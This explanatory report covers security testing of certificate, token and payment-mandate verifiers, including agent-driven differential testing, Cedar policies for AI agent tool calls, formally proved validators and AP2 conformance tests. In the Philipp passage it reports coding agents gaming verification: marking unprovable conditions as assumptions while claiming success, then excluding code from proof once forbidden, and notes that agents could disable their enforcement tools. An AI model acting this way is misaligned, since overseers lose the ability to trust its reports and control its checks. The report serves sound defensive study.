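Most earlier studies stopped after finding faults in the libraries. Chai also identifies applications that depend on a library with an ambiguity. Villa and colleagues built a map of direct and indirect dependencies from the 50,000 open-source projects that one index ranks as most critical. An agent then reads each application's configuration and its use of the library, looking only for reliance on the one guarantee the library doesn't provide. If it finds that reliance, it tries to confirm the problem with a working demonstration on an isolated copy of the application.

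### What the evaluation found

The tests covered 47 libraries in eight programming languages: 13 for X.509, 23 for JWT and 11 for SAML. Chai found 147 different patterns of acceptance and rejection from 1,500 certificates. The strongest earlier tool, a machine-learning generator called MLCerts, found 73 from about 500,000 certificates. Chai's run cost $52.50, compared with about $560 for MLCerts.

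These costs include AI models and graphics processors but not ordinary computing or people's time. Chai needs no hand-written grammar, but it still has about 20,000 lines of code for X.509, 15,000 for JWT and 17,000 for SAML. Adding a fourth format would take substantial work, even with a coding agent helping to write the adapters.

There were fewer earlier tools to compare with for JWT and SAML, so Villa and colleagues also built a simple random tester that used the same builder but no agent. This gives a fairer idea of what the agent contributes. Chai found 50 differences for JWT and 17 for SAML, more than any of the alternatives. It was the only tool to find 132 of its 147 differences for X.509, 39 of its 50 for JWT and 12 of its 17 for SAML. But MLCerts found 43 X.509 differences that Chai missed, so testers with the resources have reason to run both. The choice of model mattered less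 than one might expect, and none of the four tested, including one with openly available weights, led on all three formats.

As in the earlier studies, the number of differences is not a count of bugs. Villa and colleagues argue that the differences Chai finds are more useful because many involve only a few libraries accepting a message that the rest reject, which they treat as a strong sign of a fault in those few. That is usually a sensible guess, but it would have misled the testers of 2014 about the valid chain with a path length of zero.

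The paper lists 16 flaws in libraries, all of them false accepts. Villa and colleagues confirmed all 16 themselves, and the developers of the X.509 libraries have acknowledged the flaws in theirs. Most of the libraries remain unnamed while disclosure continues. One is used by a major web browser, and another ships with major versions of Linux.

The paper's larger claim, of more than 100 vulnerabilities, rests mostly on applications. The researchers traced two ambiguities to the projects that might inherit them and shortlisted the 300 most important. In 159 of these, the agents' first pass produced an apparent demonstration of a vulnerability. The researchers were still examining these results when they published, so the total is provisional. The agents now find candidates faster than people can review them, and preparing one disclosure takes two to five hours, so reporting all 159 would take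 about 320 to 800 hours if they proved genuine.

### Two flaws that an earlier AI audit missed

The best-documented findings are two flaws in a function that wolfSSL provides for programs originally written to use OpenSSL. To check a certificate, the function temporarily adds the intermediates supplied by the other party to its list of possible issuers. It should remove any that do not lead to a trusted root, but the removal step looked them up by an optional identifier and could miss one. The untrusted intermediate then stayed on the list, and the function accepted the certificate it had signed. The second flaw was that, on very long chains, the function could reach its maximum depth before it reached a trusted root, and it then reported success because the last signature it had checked was valid.

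In both cases, wolfSSL checked signatures correctly but failed to confirm that the chain began with a key the verifier already trusted. The company reproduced the first flaw within about ninety minutes of the report and fixed it in version 5.9.2.

The two flaws put at risk far fewer devices than the billions that, as Villa and colleagues stress, run wolfSSL's code for secure connections. According to wolfSSL (2026), the first flaw affects only programs that turn on the OpenSSL-compatible features and call this function with intermediate certificates from outside. wolfSSL's ordinary secure connections do not use the function. NVD's *CVE-2026-11999 Detail* gives the same limits for the second flaw. Both records describe the flaws as critical for programs that do call the function, for example to check signed software.

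A few months earlier, Anthropic had run its Claude Mythos Preview model on wolfSSL's source code. wolfSSL reported that the audit led to eight CVE numbers and to version 5.9.1, and that the other models it spent thousands of dollars a month on had found none of these problems. Version 5.9.1 still contained both flaws that Chai later found. Mythos looked closely at the function containing them, and Anthropic's *ANT-2026-K8YY7WWS · wolfSSL* credits it with discovering that 5.9.1 had only partly repaired a skipped signature check there. The audit covered about two million lines of code while Chai tested one task, so the two methods can't be compared fairly, but the result shows that a capable audit can find one serious fault in a function and miss two others.

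Villa and colleagues also ran a more direct comparison. They gave wolfSSL's source code to two general coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and asked for a flaw in certificate validation. They ran each agent ten times under each of three conditions. Codex never found either flaw. Claude Code found the removal flaw once in 30 runs and the depth flaw far more often. Without a hint, it found the depth flaw in seven of ten runs according to the paper's text, but in all ten according to its table.

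Chai found the removal flaw after spending $1.07 and the depth flaw after $2.05. A run of Claude Code without a hint cost $2.15 on average, so reading the code cost about as much as using Chai for the depth flaw and needed no adapters for other libraries. Chai's advantage was in finding the removal flaw, which was subtler.

### When the library and the application each trust the other

An ambiguity becomes dangerous when application developers and library developers each assume that the other's code makes a check. Villa and colleagues illustrate this with an older case that Chai did not discover. The JWT standards allow a token to carry the public key that verifies it, and the JavaScript library node-jose used that key by default to check the signature (CVE-2018-0114). A valid signature therefore showed only that the sender held some key, which the sender could have just generated.

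The library's developers had left applications to decide which keys to trust, but application developers assumed that a token was trustworthy if it passed verification. Since the 2018 fix, applications have had to opt in to the behavior. Sheffer and colleagues require the application to confirm that the key belongs to the issuer named in the token. This rule is clear, but it still relies on application developers, who had misunderstood what successful verification meant.

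One ambiguity Chai found is about when two tokens are the same. JWTs encode their contents as ordinary letters and digits. Any sequence of bytes has one standard encoding, but a lenient decoder also accepts others. One library's developers deliberately chose a lenient decoder to stay compatible with existing tokens. Its signature check is sound because the alternative encodings decode to the same bytes.

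An open-source application built on this library kept a list of revoked tokens and checked the text of each incoming token against it. The library accepted different spellings of the same token, so an attacker could respell a revoked token to avoid matching the list, and it would still verify. Logging out therefore did not fully end the session. Villa and colleagues confirmed this on a running copy. The attacker must already hold a valid token, which stops working when it expires. Requiring one standard form for agent credentials, as Asor insists, would prevent this mismatch.

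The other ambiguity the researchers traced was in SAML. To catch a replayed assertion, a system needs a record of the assertions it has already accepted, but the standard does not say which part of the system should keep it. Some libraries keep this record themselves, many leave it to the caller, and others keep it only if configured to. In one widely deployed identity service, one login path kept such a record and another did not, so someone who captured a signed response could use it repeatedly.

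Yang and colleagues found a similar division over expiry. Twenty of their 43 libraries checked a token's expiry time automatically, while the rest either had no such check or ran it only when the application requested it. AP2 recommends giving an agent's open mandate the shortest lifetime that lets it finish its task. A short lifetime has no effect if the shop's developers wrongly assume the library enforces it.

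Villa and colleagues traced no X.509 ambiguities into applications. They suggest that most of X.509's complexity is inside the libraries, and that applications usually rely on an operating system or language runtime to do all of the verification. With JWT and SAML, the application assembles the verification itself. AP2's mandates are closer to JWT and SAML, because the shop has to check the basket against the user's limits after it has checked the signatures. Tests of the underlying library would not cover the check against the user's limits. Villa and colleagues recommend safer defaults and a public catalogue of the security properties that each library leaves to its callers.

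### Language models that write the tests

In Chai, the agent decides what to try and ordinary code builds the message. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLMs in Aiding Compliance Testing of PKCS#1-v1.5* (Kozyreva and Hoque, 2026) instead measures how often a language model correctly writes the code that builds the message.

They tested PKCS#1 v1.5, the common RSA signature format that Chau's follow-up study had also examined. A verifier takes a signature *S* and the signer's public key (*n*, *e*) and computes *S*^*e* mod *n*. The result should consist of a fixed opening, padding, a separator, and a small structure that names the hash algorithm and contains the hash of the message. The padding must exactly fill the space that the other parts leave. A verifier that checks any of this loosely may accept a forged signature.

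Kozyreva and Hoque wrote the signature format down by hand as 20 grammar rules and 8 constraints. A program randomly altered this grammar to produce 1,500 variants, and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano wrote a script for each variant to generate messages that followed it. The scripts produced 30,000 tests, which the researchers ran on 48 libraries. They took the correct answers from the formally proved oracle in Morpheus, an earlier tool for the same format.

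Morpheus had found 13 categories of violation, not counting simple incompatibilities. The new tests reproduced 10 of them, including all five that could allow forgery. They also revealed one discrepancy that Morpheus had not reported. LibTomCrypt did not require the encoded message to start with the correct byte. A second library, CryptX, had the same fault because it uses LibTomCrypt's code.

All but three of the 1,500 scripts ran, but only 262 (17.5%) faithfully implemented the grammar given to the model. The most common failure, in 440 scripts, was to drop some of the rules when the altered grammar contradicted itself, which a human programmer would also have had to do. In 402, the model made the intended change but got the length of the padding wrong, usually because it used a fixed number or a simplified formula. Another 270 left out part of the change for no apparent reason, and 106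 produced text that looked nothing like a signature. The remaining 17 left out the change entirely and tested the standard format.

Most of these failures would have been hard to notice, because the faulty scripts still ran and nearly always produced varied output. The failures also explain why the tests missed three categories. In each, the program had produced a grammar that would have exposed the fault if the script had followed it. One was a failure to enforce the minimum padding length, where the scripts either kept the normal length or could not reconcile the altered rule with the total message length. Kozyreva and Hoque propose checking that each altered grammar is consistent before giving it to the model, and checking each test against that grammar before using it.

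The result supports Chai's use of a deterministic builder for encoding and signing, although the two studies differ too much for a direct comparison. Kozyreva and Hoque tested only GPT-5-nano, a small model. A stronger model would probably make fewer arithmetic mistakes, but scripts that ran without errors still might not test what they should.

Both studies detect errors through disagreements. Kozyreva and Hoque compared the libraries with a proved oracle, so a mistake common to all 48 could still show up. Chai compares libraries only with each other, and Villa and colleagues state that an issue surfaces only when at least two of them disagree on the same input. If every library left out the same step, as happened with stringprep, no message from an agent would reveal it. The choice of libraries matters for the same reason. Villa and colleagues observe that very permissive implementations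 add noise, which makes them easy to leave out, even though they may need the most scrutiny. Chai also cannot test a new agent protocol that has only one implementation.

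## Cedar and the proved validators: testing code against a formal model

An executable formal model may reveal errors that comparing libraries cannot. The tester gives the same input to the model and the real program, and treats the model's answer as correct. Amazon tests Cedar, its language for authorization rules, this way, and Cedar now controls what some AI agents may do.

### Cedar and agents' tool calls

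Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs AgentCore, a service that hosts AI agents for other companies. The agents call their tools, such as one that issues refunds, through a gateway. In March 2026, AWS announced in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* that customers could attach policies to this gateway, which checks each tool call against them before the call runs.

The customers write these policies in Cedar. According to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, once a customer attaches a policy, the gateway blocks every call that no policy permits. It also omits from the agent's tool list any tool that the policies would always deny.

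A Cedar policy can use facts about the user, which come from a JWT that the model cannot alter, and the details of the call, which the model supplies. Cedar can therefore enforce a limit on an amount but cannot check whether the user wanted that amount. If the gateway is set to AWS's LOG_ONLY mode, it records a denial but lets the call through.

### A policy for the $200 agent

Suppose the user's agent may spend up to $200 at one shop, through a tool that buys only from that shop, and may not buy gift cards. Two Cedar policies can express this, with amounts in whole dollars. (A real version would also name the user and the gateway.)

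```
permit (principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"ShopTool__purchase",
  resource)
when { context.input.amount <= 200 };

forbid (principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"ShopTool__purchase",
  resource)
when { context.input.category == "gift_card" };
```

Cedar allows a request only if at least one permit policy matches it and no forbid policy does.

| Request | Permit matches? | Forbid matches? | Decision |
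|---|---|---|---|
| $75 of groceries | Yes | No | Allow |
| $75 gift card | Yes | Yes | Deny, because forbid overrides permit |
| $300 of groceries | No | No | Deny by default |
| Deleting the user's account | No | No | Deny by default |

Even a policy this short can differ from what its author meant. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes an example where refunds "are limited to $500 or less", but the policy beneath it requires an amount below 500, so it would deny a refund of exactly $500.

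A missing field is more dangerous. If the request for a gift card has no category, the forbid policy's condition causes an error. Cedar ignores a policy that causes an error, so only the permit policy counts and the purchase goes through. Asor's draft and AP2 instead deny a request when the verifier cannot evaluate a limit. Cedar relies on a separate program, the validator, to check policies before use. The validator compares each policy with a schema, which describes the data that requests may contain, and should reject any policy that could cause such an error on a request that fits the schema.

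Cedar also evaluates each request without reference to earlier ones (InfoQ, 2026), so two $150 baskets would both pass a $200 limit. AWS has since added Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that can count or sum earlier actions. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the total covers one session and at most 24 hours, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. A new session starts from zero, so the $200 limit holds only if the agent cannot open sessions at will. A limit meant to last until Friday may also need to cover more than 24 hours.

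### How AWS builds and tests Cedar

AWS engineers wrote Cedar's core twice, once as a formal model in Lean and once as production code in Rust, as Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) describe in *How We Built Cedar*. Lean is a language for writing programs and proving theorems about them, with a computer checking each proof. The model has 1,673 lines and the production code has 15,693, partly because the production code includes optimizations, error messages and a parser that the model lacks.

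The engineers proved that in the model a forbid policy always overrides a permit policy, that Cedar denies a request unless some permit policy matches, and that the order of the policies never changes the decision. They also proved that skipping policies irrelevant to a request is safe, that a policy which passes the validator never causes a type error, and that every function finishes.

These theorems are about the Lean model, but customers run the Rust code. In 2024, tools for proving Rust code correct could not handle much of Rust's standard library, and running the Lean version in production would have left engineers debugging compiler-generated C code. AWS therefore tests whether the two versions agree instead of proving it. A program generates random policies, data and requests, runs both versions on them and reports any difference.

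The generator creates a schema first, then data, policies and requests that fit it. If it made each part independently, most policies would refer to things that did not exist, and the tests would mainly test error handling. A second generator deliberately includes conditions of the wrong type. The tests reached every line of code, but 35.5% of the conditions in a typical run were still just "true" or "false". A later generator reduced the share to 9.7%.

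In 2024 each test ran for six hours a day and usually covered millions of inputs. *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs*, by AWS engineer Pant (2026), reports about 100 million comparisons a night. The Lean project's account of Cedar reports that the model takes 5 microseconds per test and the Rust code takes 7, so the model does not slow the testing down. AWS releases a new version only when the model, proofs and comparison tests are up to date.

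### What the proofs and the random tests found

Work on the proofs exposed four bugs, all in the validator. One made it run forever on certain policies. The random tests had missed this bug because they were extremely unlikely to generate such a policy.

Random testing found 21 more.

| Random test | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| Rust and Lean make the same authorization decision | 6 |
| Rust and Lean validators agree | 4 |
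| A policy survives being printed and parsed again | 6 |
| A policy survives reformatting | 2 |
| A validated policy never causes a type error | 3 |
| The parser withstands random bytes | 0 |

Only the first two tests used the Lean model, so it accounts for 10 of the 21. The others check a general property of the Rust code and need no model.

Four of the six disagreements over decisions concerned the handling of internet addresses, and in one of these the model was wrong because it rejected a valid address. Another arose because the model and the code measured the length of a text differently. There are several defensible ways to measure it, and AWS dropped the feature before release. Tests that combined several permit and forbid policies found no bugs, which is reassuring, though the rule for combining them takes only a few lines of code.

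Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that random testing missed. For three, the generator never produced the input that would trigger the bug. Three others required malformed input, and the last three were in functions that no test called. The most worrying bug was an error in how the Rust code evaluated `in`, the operation that decides whether a user belongs to a group. Policies use `in` constantly, and a theorem about the Lean model doesn't rule out a mistake in the Rust code.

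### Flaws in the code around Cedar

In July and August 2026 the vulnerability database OSV published three flaws, each rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity, in packages that connect Cedar to other software. Two were in CedarJava, which lets Java programs use the Rust code. OSV's *CVE-2026-55772* (2026) explains that CedarJava reserved certain field names to mark references to users and resources but did not check whether ordinary data used those names, so Cedar could mistake data for a reference. OSV's *CVE-2026-55773* (2026) reports that CedarJava did not escape special characters when it converted values into policy text, so data could become part of a rule.

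OSV's *CVE-2026-49473* (2026) describes the third flaw, in a package that puts Cedar in front of web applications. The package used the whole web address to decide which action a request involved, while the application ignored everything after the path. Cedar could therefore apply a lenient rule meant for one action while the application carried out another. Two programs had read the same text differently, as with the null characters of 2009. No proof about Cedar's model covers any of these three packages.

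### ARMOR and Verdict

Two research teams have applied formal proof to X.509 validation. Debnath, Jenkins and colleagues (2024) wrote *ARMOR* in Agda, which, like Lean, is a language for writing both programs and proofs. They proved that its parser accepts exactly the certificates that fit their formal description of the format, that *ARMOR* builds exactly the chains their specification allows, and that each of its checks on a certificate's contents matches the stated rule.

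ARMOR does not check revocation or host names. Neither its code for canonicalizing names nor the Python program that joins its parts has been proved correct. It is also much slower than ordinary libraries and uses far more memory, so its developers recommend it where correctness matters more than speed, or as an oracle for testing other libraries.

The ARMOR paper compares ARMOR with 11 libraries on random samples from four million certificates. ARMOR agreed with most of the libraries at least 99.48% of the time. In nearly all the remaining cases, about 10,000 certificates, ARMOR followed the standard more strictly or supported a feature the other library lacked. But ARMOR wrongly rejected five certificates because its specification misstated one rule. Comparison with unproved libraries exposed this error, which the proof could not have caught because the code did exactly what the specification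 required.

Part of the trouble is that the standard contradicts itself. Debnath and colleagues point out that one sentence of RFC 5280 requires serial numbers to be positive, while another requires them only to be non-negative, so anyone who formalizes the standard has to choose whether to allow zero.

*Verdict* treats such choices as an input. Lin, McLoughlin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Practical, End-to-End Formally Verified X.509 Certificate Validators with Verdict*, prove that their validator accepts a site's certificate if and only if there is a sequence of certificates *C*₁, …, *C*ₙ such that:

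- *C*₁ is the site's certificate, *C*ₙ is a trusted root, and any others come from the supplied intermediates
- *C*ᵢ₊₁ issued *C*ᵢ for every *i* < *n*, which includes a check of the signature
- no certificate appears twice
- the chosen policy accepts the whole sequence

The policy is a short set of logical rules, which Verdict converts into Rust code with a proof that the code is equivalent to the rules. Lin and colleagues wrote policies that reproduce the behavior of Chrome, Firefox and OpenSSL. With these policies, Verdict matched all three on more than ten million certificates from public logs, at a competitive speed. Earlier proved validators were 10 to 100 times slower than ordinary ones.

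Writing the policies revealed differences among the three programs. When Chrome matches an issuer's name, it ignores case and extra spaces. Firefox compares the names unchanged, and OpenSSL counts more characters as spaces than Chrome does. Firefox also accepts a site certificate whose key may sign other certificates, which the standard forbids.

Lin and colleagues also proved properties that some widely used libraries lacked. Early versions of OpenSSL and GnuTLS did not try every possible chain, which caused a large outage in 2020. Verdict's proof covers every chain without repeated certificates. It also shows that two different byte sequences never parse to the same certificate, which rules out bugs the researchers found in popular libraries.

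If Verdict matches Chrome, it also reproduces any mistakes Chrome makes. The researchers proved only that their policies meet a subset of the standard's requirements. Secure Foundations, the project that hosts Verdict's documentation, still describes it as very experimental.

A proved parser can be useful as a test oracle even if nobody deploys it. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *VUPER*, built one for a compact format used in mobile networks and compared it with 11 other parsers, four of them commercial. They found 20 types of inconsistency and demonstrated four attacks on open-source network software. Their parser was about four times slower than C libraries, but speed matters little for testing.

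### Correct proofs of the wrong property

ARMOR's five wrong rejections illustrate the general objection that a proof shows only that a program meets its specification. Philipp (2026) provides more serious examples in *The Prover Is the Judge*, which had coding agents write and prove security software, including X.509 code. An automatic prover confirmed all 49,280 conditions it was given, but the software still had real defects.

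In the code for SSH, a protocol for remote login, an agent swapped two fields when it derived the encryption keys. Every proof passed because the specification did not state the order of the fields. The connection appeared to open, but the first encrypted message failed against OpenSSH, an independent implementation. Another component encoded messages correctly only for its smallest parameter set, and published test vectors for the larger sets exposed the error.

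The count of 49,280 also combines strong and weak guarantees. The proofs for the SSH code showed only that it could not fail with errors such as overflows. The proofs for the X.509 code showed that the parser followed the format, but the parts that handle signatures had only the weaker guarantee.

The agents sometimes avoided the proof. One marked the conditions it could not prove as assumptions and reported success. After Philipp prohibited this, an agent excluded sections of code from the proof instead. Still, three of the components took a total of about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in model fees. Philipp estimates that this is 20 to 40 times cheaper than comparable work by hand, though the estimate is based on a single comparison.

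Cedar's theorems leave a similar gap, because they hold for every policy, including one with the wrong limit. AWS's analysis tool narrows this gap by translating policies into formulas for a solver. The tool can find a policy that allows everything or nothing, and compare two versions of a policy. In AWS's example, someone adds a condition to the exception in a discount rule. The new rule looks stricter, but it allows an order for 73 limited-edition items that the old rule blocked. In *SymCert* (unrelated to the earlier SymCerts), Torlak (2026) warns that mistakes in such translations are hard to catch by testing alone, so AWS requires a proof for each new analysis.

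The tool cannot determine what the policy writer intended. *AutoCedar* (2026), a system in which a language model writes Cedar policies and corrects them using the analysis, satisfied the formal target in all 221 tasks that supplied one. In 200 cases that tested how well it captured intent, 89.0% of its policies were equivalent to the reference policy, compared with 66.0% when the same model wrote policies directly.

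### Listing and testing what remains unproved

The usual reply to the objection is that the unproved parts are few enough to list and test. Lin and colleagues list Verdict's unproved parts as the specification, the policy, the Rust compiler, the proof tool Verus and the code that calls the cryptographic library.

Philipp (2026) made such lists compulsory in a later project, *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*. AI agents wrote all the code and proofs, and a human reviewed only the specifications. After that review, the agents implementing a specification were not allowed to edit it. Each component came with a "trust manifest" listing every assumption it relied on, and a tool raised an error if the code skipped a proof that the manifest didn't list.

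The agents built checkers for the answers that solvers give. Anyone can test a solution that a solver finds for a set of conditions, but an answer of "no solution" leaves nothing to test. Verus accepts a program when a solver called z3 answers "no solution" to each of its queries. In Philipp's project, z3 had to supply a proof with each "no solution" answer, and a small proved checker examined it. The checkers certified all 3,726 queries from 20 Rust packages. The project also found errors in three existing proof checkers and five solvers. Four of the solvers, including z3, sometimes wrongly reported "no solution", while the fifth produced valid proofs about a different problem from the one it had received. Nothing suggests that these errors affected Verdict's proofs, but using Verus without such checks means relying on z3 to be correct.

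Philipp also tested the new checkers with mutation testing, which plants small faults in a program to see whether the checks detect them. One altered checker had its instructions for reporting success and failure swapped, so it printed "verified" every time it rejected something. It still passed its proof, because the proof covered only the checker's decision and not how that decision was reported. Philipp extended the proof so that the altered version fails, though the few lines that print the verdict remain unproved.

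Philipp also planted defects to test the safeguards as a whole. The proved checkers stopped every attack, but the tools that enforced the rules on agents had six gaps that let some through. Philipp then fixed the gaps. The tools still run under the agents' own user account, so an agent that tried to disable them might succeed.

*CompCert4Lean* (2026) applied similar tests to a much larger program. Coding agents took six weeks to port CompCert, a proved compiler for the C language, to Lean. The port is proved against its own definition of C, not the original's, so the developers compared the two compilers on 22,062 test records. They attribute all 37 differences in output to programs whose behavior C leaves undefined or to mixing code from different compilers. They also planted faults in the port's stages, and the tests caught every one. The developers acknowledge that these tests check the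 compiler but not the definition of C behind the proof, which they compared with the original in separate audits.

Listing the unproved parts helps only if someone tests each one. AWS knew by 2024 that its random tests had missed bugs in functions the tests never called and in the handling of malformed input. The three flaws of 2026 were in packages outside the core that those tests compare with the model.

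## Payment mandates: the AP2 conformance suite

The AP2 conformance suite takes its expected answers from the development kit (SDK) that Google publishes with the protocol. This is much less work than writing a formal model to produce them, as AWS had to do before testing Cedar, but any error in the SDK then counts as correct.

### Open and closed mandates

Google announced AP2 in September 2025. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes version 0.2, which came out on 28 April 2026, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*. Google announced in *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that it was transferring ownership of AP2 to the alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. Two FIDO working groups will continue the specification. They also have a second design to consider, Verifiable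 Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google and has contributed, according to FIDO's chief technology officer, Kaushik. The final standard may therefore differ from version 0.2.

AP2 has two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate authorizes a basket, and the shop verifies this mandate. A payment mandate authorizes the payment for that basket. Its verifiers are the credential provider (for example, a digital wallet that holds the user's cards), the card network if there is one, and the shop's payment processor. Each kind can be open or closed.

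| | Open mandate | Closed mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout | The shops and items that the user permits | One basket, which the shop has signed |
| Payment | Limits such as a maximum amount, permitted payees and permitted cards | One amount, payee and card, for one basket |

In AP2's direct mode, the agent drafts both closed mandates for a finished basket, and the user is present to approve them on a screen. In autonomous mode, the user approves open mandates in advance so that the agent can buy something later. The agent then signs the closed mandates with its own key and presents the open ones to show that it had permission.

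A bank or other issuer can give the user a digital credential whose key signs the mandates to show the user's approval. Alternatively, the company that provides the agent can sign with its own key once the user has approved, but then every verifier has to trust that company. AP2 treats all language models as potential attackers, so it forbids a model from running the approval screen and requires deterministic code for verification.

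### One purchase through the checks

One example in the documentation resembles the $200 case used earlier. A user lets an agent buy one pair of sneakers from one shop for at most $200, under open mandates that last an hour. The agent finds the sneakers for $199. It signs the closed payment mandate 13 seconds after the open mandates are created, and the closed checkout mandate 6 seconds after that.

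Each verifier starts with a key it already trusts, which in this example belongs to the agent's provider. It uses this key to check the signature on the open mandate. The open mandate contains the agent's public key, which the verifier uses to check the closed mandate. As in Asor's design, the closed mandate contains a hash of its parent, the open mandate.

Both sides then check the constraints. The payment side checks that 19,900 cents is within the limit of 20,000, that the currency matches, and that the payee is on the permitted list. The shop checks that it is a permitted shop and that the basket contains what the user asked for.

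The rule for baskets is harder to implement than it looks. In another of AP2's examples, the user wants one pair of shoes, either red or blue, and one pair of socks. A basket with both the red and the blue shoes is invalid, even though it has the right number of items and each is permitted. A verifier that only looked up each item in the lists would wrongly accept it. The verifier has to match every item in the basket to a different item in the request, with nothing left over on either side. AP2 suggests treating this as a maximum-flow problem, a standard calculation of how much can pass through a network of limited connections.

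The verifiers must also confirm that the payment belongs to the basket. The shop signs the basket before the agent closes either mandate, and both closed mandates contain a hash of it. The shop recomputes the hash from its latest version of the basket, and the payment processor compares the result with the hash in the payment mandate.

Each closed mandate in the example names its recipient and includes a random value. The payment mandate is for the credential provider and the checkout mandate is for the shop, so each recipient's verifier should reject the mandate meant for the other. The verifier also checks that the mandates have not expired.

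UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension* (2026), which predates version 0.2 of AP2, requires further checks by shops that use UCP. The shop must confirm that the basket in the mandate has the shop's valid signature and that the totals and items match the current session. Once both sides have agreed to use AP2, the shop must refuse any purchase that lacks a checkout mandate, so an agent cannot avoid the checks by leaving the mandate out.

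### A $120 basket and a $160 payment

The link between basket and payment was much weaker in version 0.1. *AP2 Human-Present* (issue 211 in Google's AP2 repository) describes a shop that signs a basket containing a $120 jacket and a faulty agent that writes a payment mandate for $160. If the user missed the difference on the approval screen, Google's sample code could still process the payment.

The specification called the payment mandate "bound" to the basket, but did not clearly define which fields had to agree or who had to reject a mismatch. The payment mandate had no field that identified the basket. Google's unfinished sample function for checking the mandate's signature received only the payment mandate, so even a finished version could not have compared it with the basket. A valid signature would have shown that the user approved both documents, but not that the documents matched.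 The fix proposed in the issue was two new fields, an identifier and a hash of the basket, and a rule requiring the credential provider, the shop and the payment processor each to compare the two documents and reject any mismatch.

Version 0.2 met part of this request. The payment mandate must now contain the hash of the signed basket, the shop must check the hash in the checkout mandate, and the processor must verify that the payment credential is "appropriately scoped to the Checkout". A payment mandate for one basket should therefore fail if it is used with a different basket.

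However, a matching hash does not show that the amounts match. A payment mandate could contain the correct hash of the $120 basket and still state an amount of $160. None of the verification rules in version 0.2 expressly requires anyone to compare that amount with the basket's total. The credential provider normally cannot compare them, because for privacy it receives the hash and not the basket. The payment processor's rule may be meant to cover the amount, but AP2 does not define the rule's phrase "appropriately scoped". In autonomous mode, a $200 limit would also allow the $160 payment. An honest shop would presumably charge only $120, but the rule requested in issue 211 was not supposed to depend on any one party behaving well.

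On 29 April 2026, a day after version 0.2 came out, *fix* (chopmob-cloud, 2026), a patch from an outside contributor, proposed adding the two fields to the older payment mandate, which was still in AP2's Python SDK. The patch had to canonicalize the basket before hashing it, because a Python program may write a price as 120.0 and a Go program may write it as 120. Version 0.2 avoids this problem by hashing the signed basket exactly as the shop encoded it.

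The patch made both new fields optional to stay compatible with existing mandates. The check would have caught an incorrect hash, but if the hash was missing, it logged a warning and let the mandate through. GitHub closed the proposal automatically when its branch broke, and chopmob-cloud resubmitted the same code as pull request 253. The payment mandate in AP2's version 0.2 documentation has neither field.

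### The 67 checks

Good Meta, a Hong Kong developer of payment software, publishes the conformance suite on a site titled *Does your agent-payment verifier actually agree with AP2?* The suite has 67 checks, using both genuine and forged mandates. Good Meta produced the expected answers with AP2's SDK at commit e1ea56d. The suite fixes the clock at a moment in late May 2026 so that mandates meant to be valid don't expire as the suite ages.

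Of the 67 checks, 62 are core, meaning a verifier must return the same result as the SDK. One failed core check fails the whole run. The other five, which Good Meta calls hardening, are stricter than AP2, and failing them does not count against a verifier. Developers connect their verifier by writing six short functions, or read the test vectors directly as JSON if they use another programming language. The site can also send the test vectors for chains of mandates to a verifier over the internet.

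The suite is independent of Google and FIDO, and Good Meta states that passing it is not an official certification. Good Meta also makes the verifier that the site displays as conformant, so the suite is less independent of that verifier. A company that wrote both from its own reading of the specification could easily make the same mistake in each. Good Meta reduces this risk by taking the answers from Google's SDK, but it still chooses which cases to include.

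Most of the checks use invalid mandates, unlike the certificate libraries' own tests in 2014. The site lists three types of forgery: altered signatures, chains with missing links, and replays. Its example of a replay is a correctly signed chain presented to the wrong shop. This chain passes the first checks and fails only the recipient check, so it is a good test of whether a verifier checks the recipient.

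Vectors of this kind cannot easily test a second use of a mandate at the right shop, because the mandate is the same both times and the correct result depends on the verifier's record of earlier uses. AP2 also allows different results. It forbids the shopping agent to sign overlapping closed mandates under one open mandate unless it has receipts rejecting the earlier ones, but credential providers, networks and payment processors MAY reject such mandates and are not required to. A verifier could therefore accept two $199 purchases under the example's open mandate and arguably still follow that rule, because the $200 limit applies to each payment and the example sets no total budget.

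A user can add a total budget or a limit on repeat purchases, and AP2 then requires the verifier to keep count. FARIGATE, another verifier for AP2 mandates, records these two limits as evidence but does not enforce them in the first version of its cloud service. A suite that gave it one mandate at a time would not show whether it enforces the limits or only records them.

A test of one verifier also cannot establish that the shop and the payment side together make every necessary comparison. In the case of the $120 basket, each could correctly check everything its role required without either comparing the amounts.

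The suite also starts too late to catch an agent that has been misled about what to buy. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) assumed that implementations follow all of AP2's rules for cryptography and message formats, which is roughly what a conformance suite tests, and looked for what could still go wrong. They listed 48 threats and rated eight as high risk in at least one type of deployment. Since no complete public deployment of AP2 was available, they built their own and demonstrated attacks that covered all eight. In many of the threats, false information reaches the agent before anyone signs, so every signature is valid but the purchase is not what the user wanted. This report later describes related experiments on what users see when they approve a purchase.

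### The SDK as the source of right answers

Good Meta argues that a written specification leaves the exact behavior open until something fixes it. If each company tested against its own reading of the specification, one might authorize a payment that another rejected. The suite takes its expected answers from the SDK, so a verifier that passes is known to match existing software.

This argument has some support, because AP2's documentation contradicts itself in several places. One sentence requires a closed checkout mandate to carry the type label `mandate.checkout.1`, while the table of fields requires `mandate.checkout`. The limit on a single payment must be a whole number of cents, but the example sets it to 100.50. The limit on a total budget has no stated unit, so a reader could take 1000.00 to mean $1,000 or $10. FARIGATE warns that the encoded examples in the documentation contain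 copying errors, and tells developers to use the SDK instead. Anyone deriving the answers from the text would have to use judgement on each of these points, but the SDK already implements one reading of each.

The record of TLS (the protocol for secure web connections) and JWT does not fully support Good Meta's further claim that test suites made them trustworthy. A suite helps with the cases its writers thought of. GnuTLS had two suites of certificate chains when it shipped the bug that made it treat errors as acceptance, and Yang and colleagues were still finding ways to forge tokens in JWT libraries in 2026.

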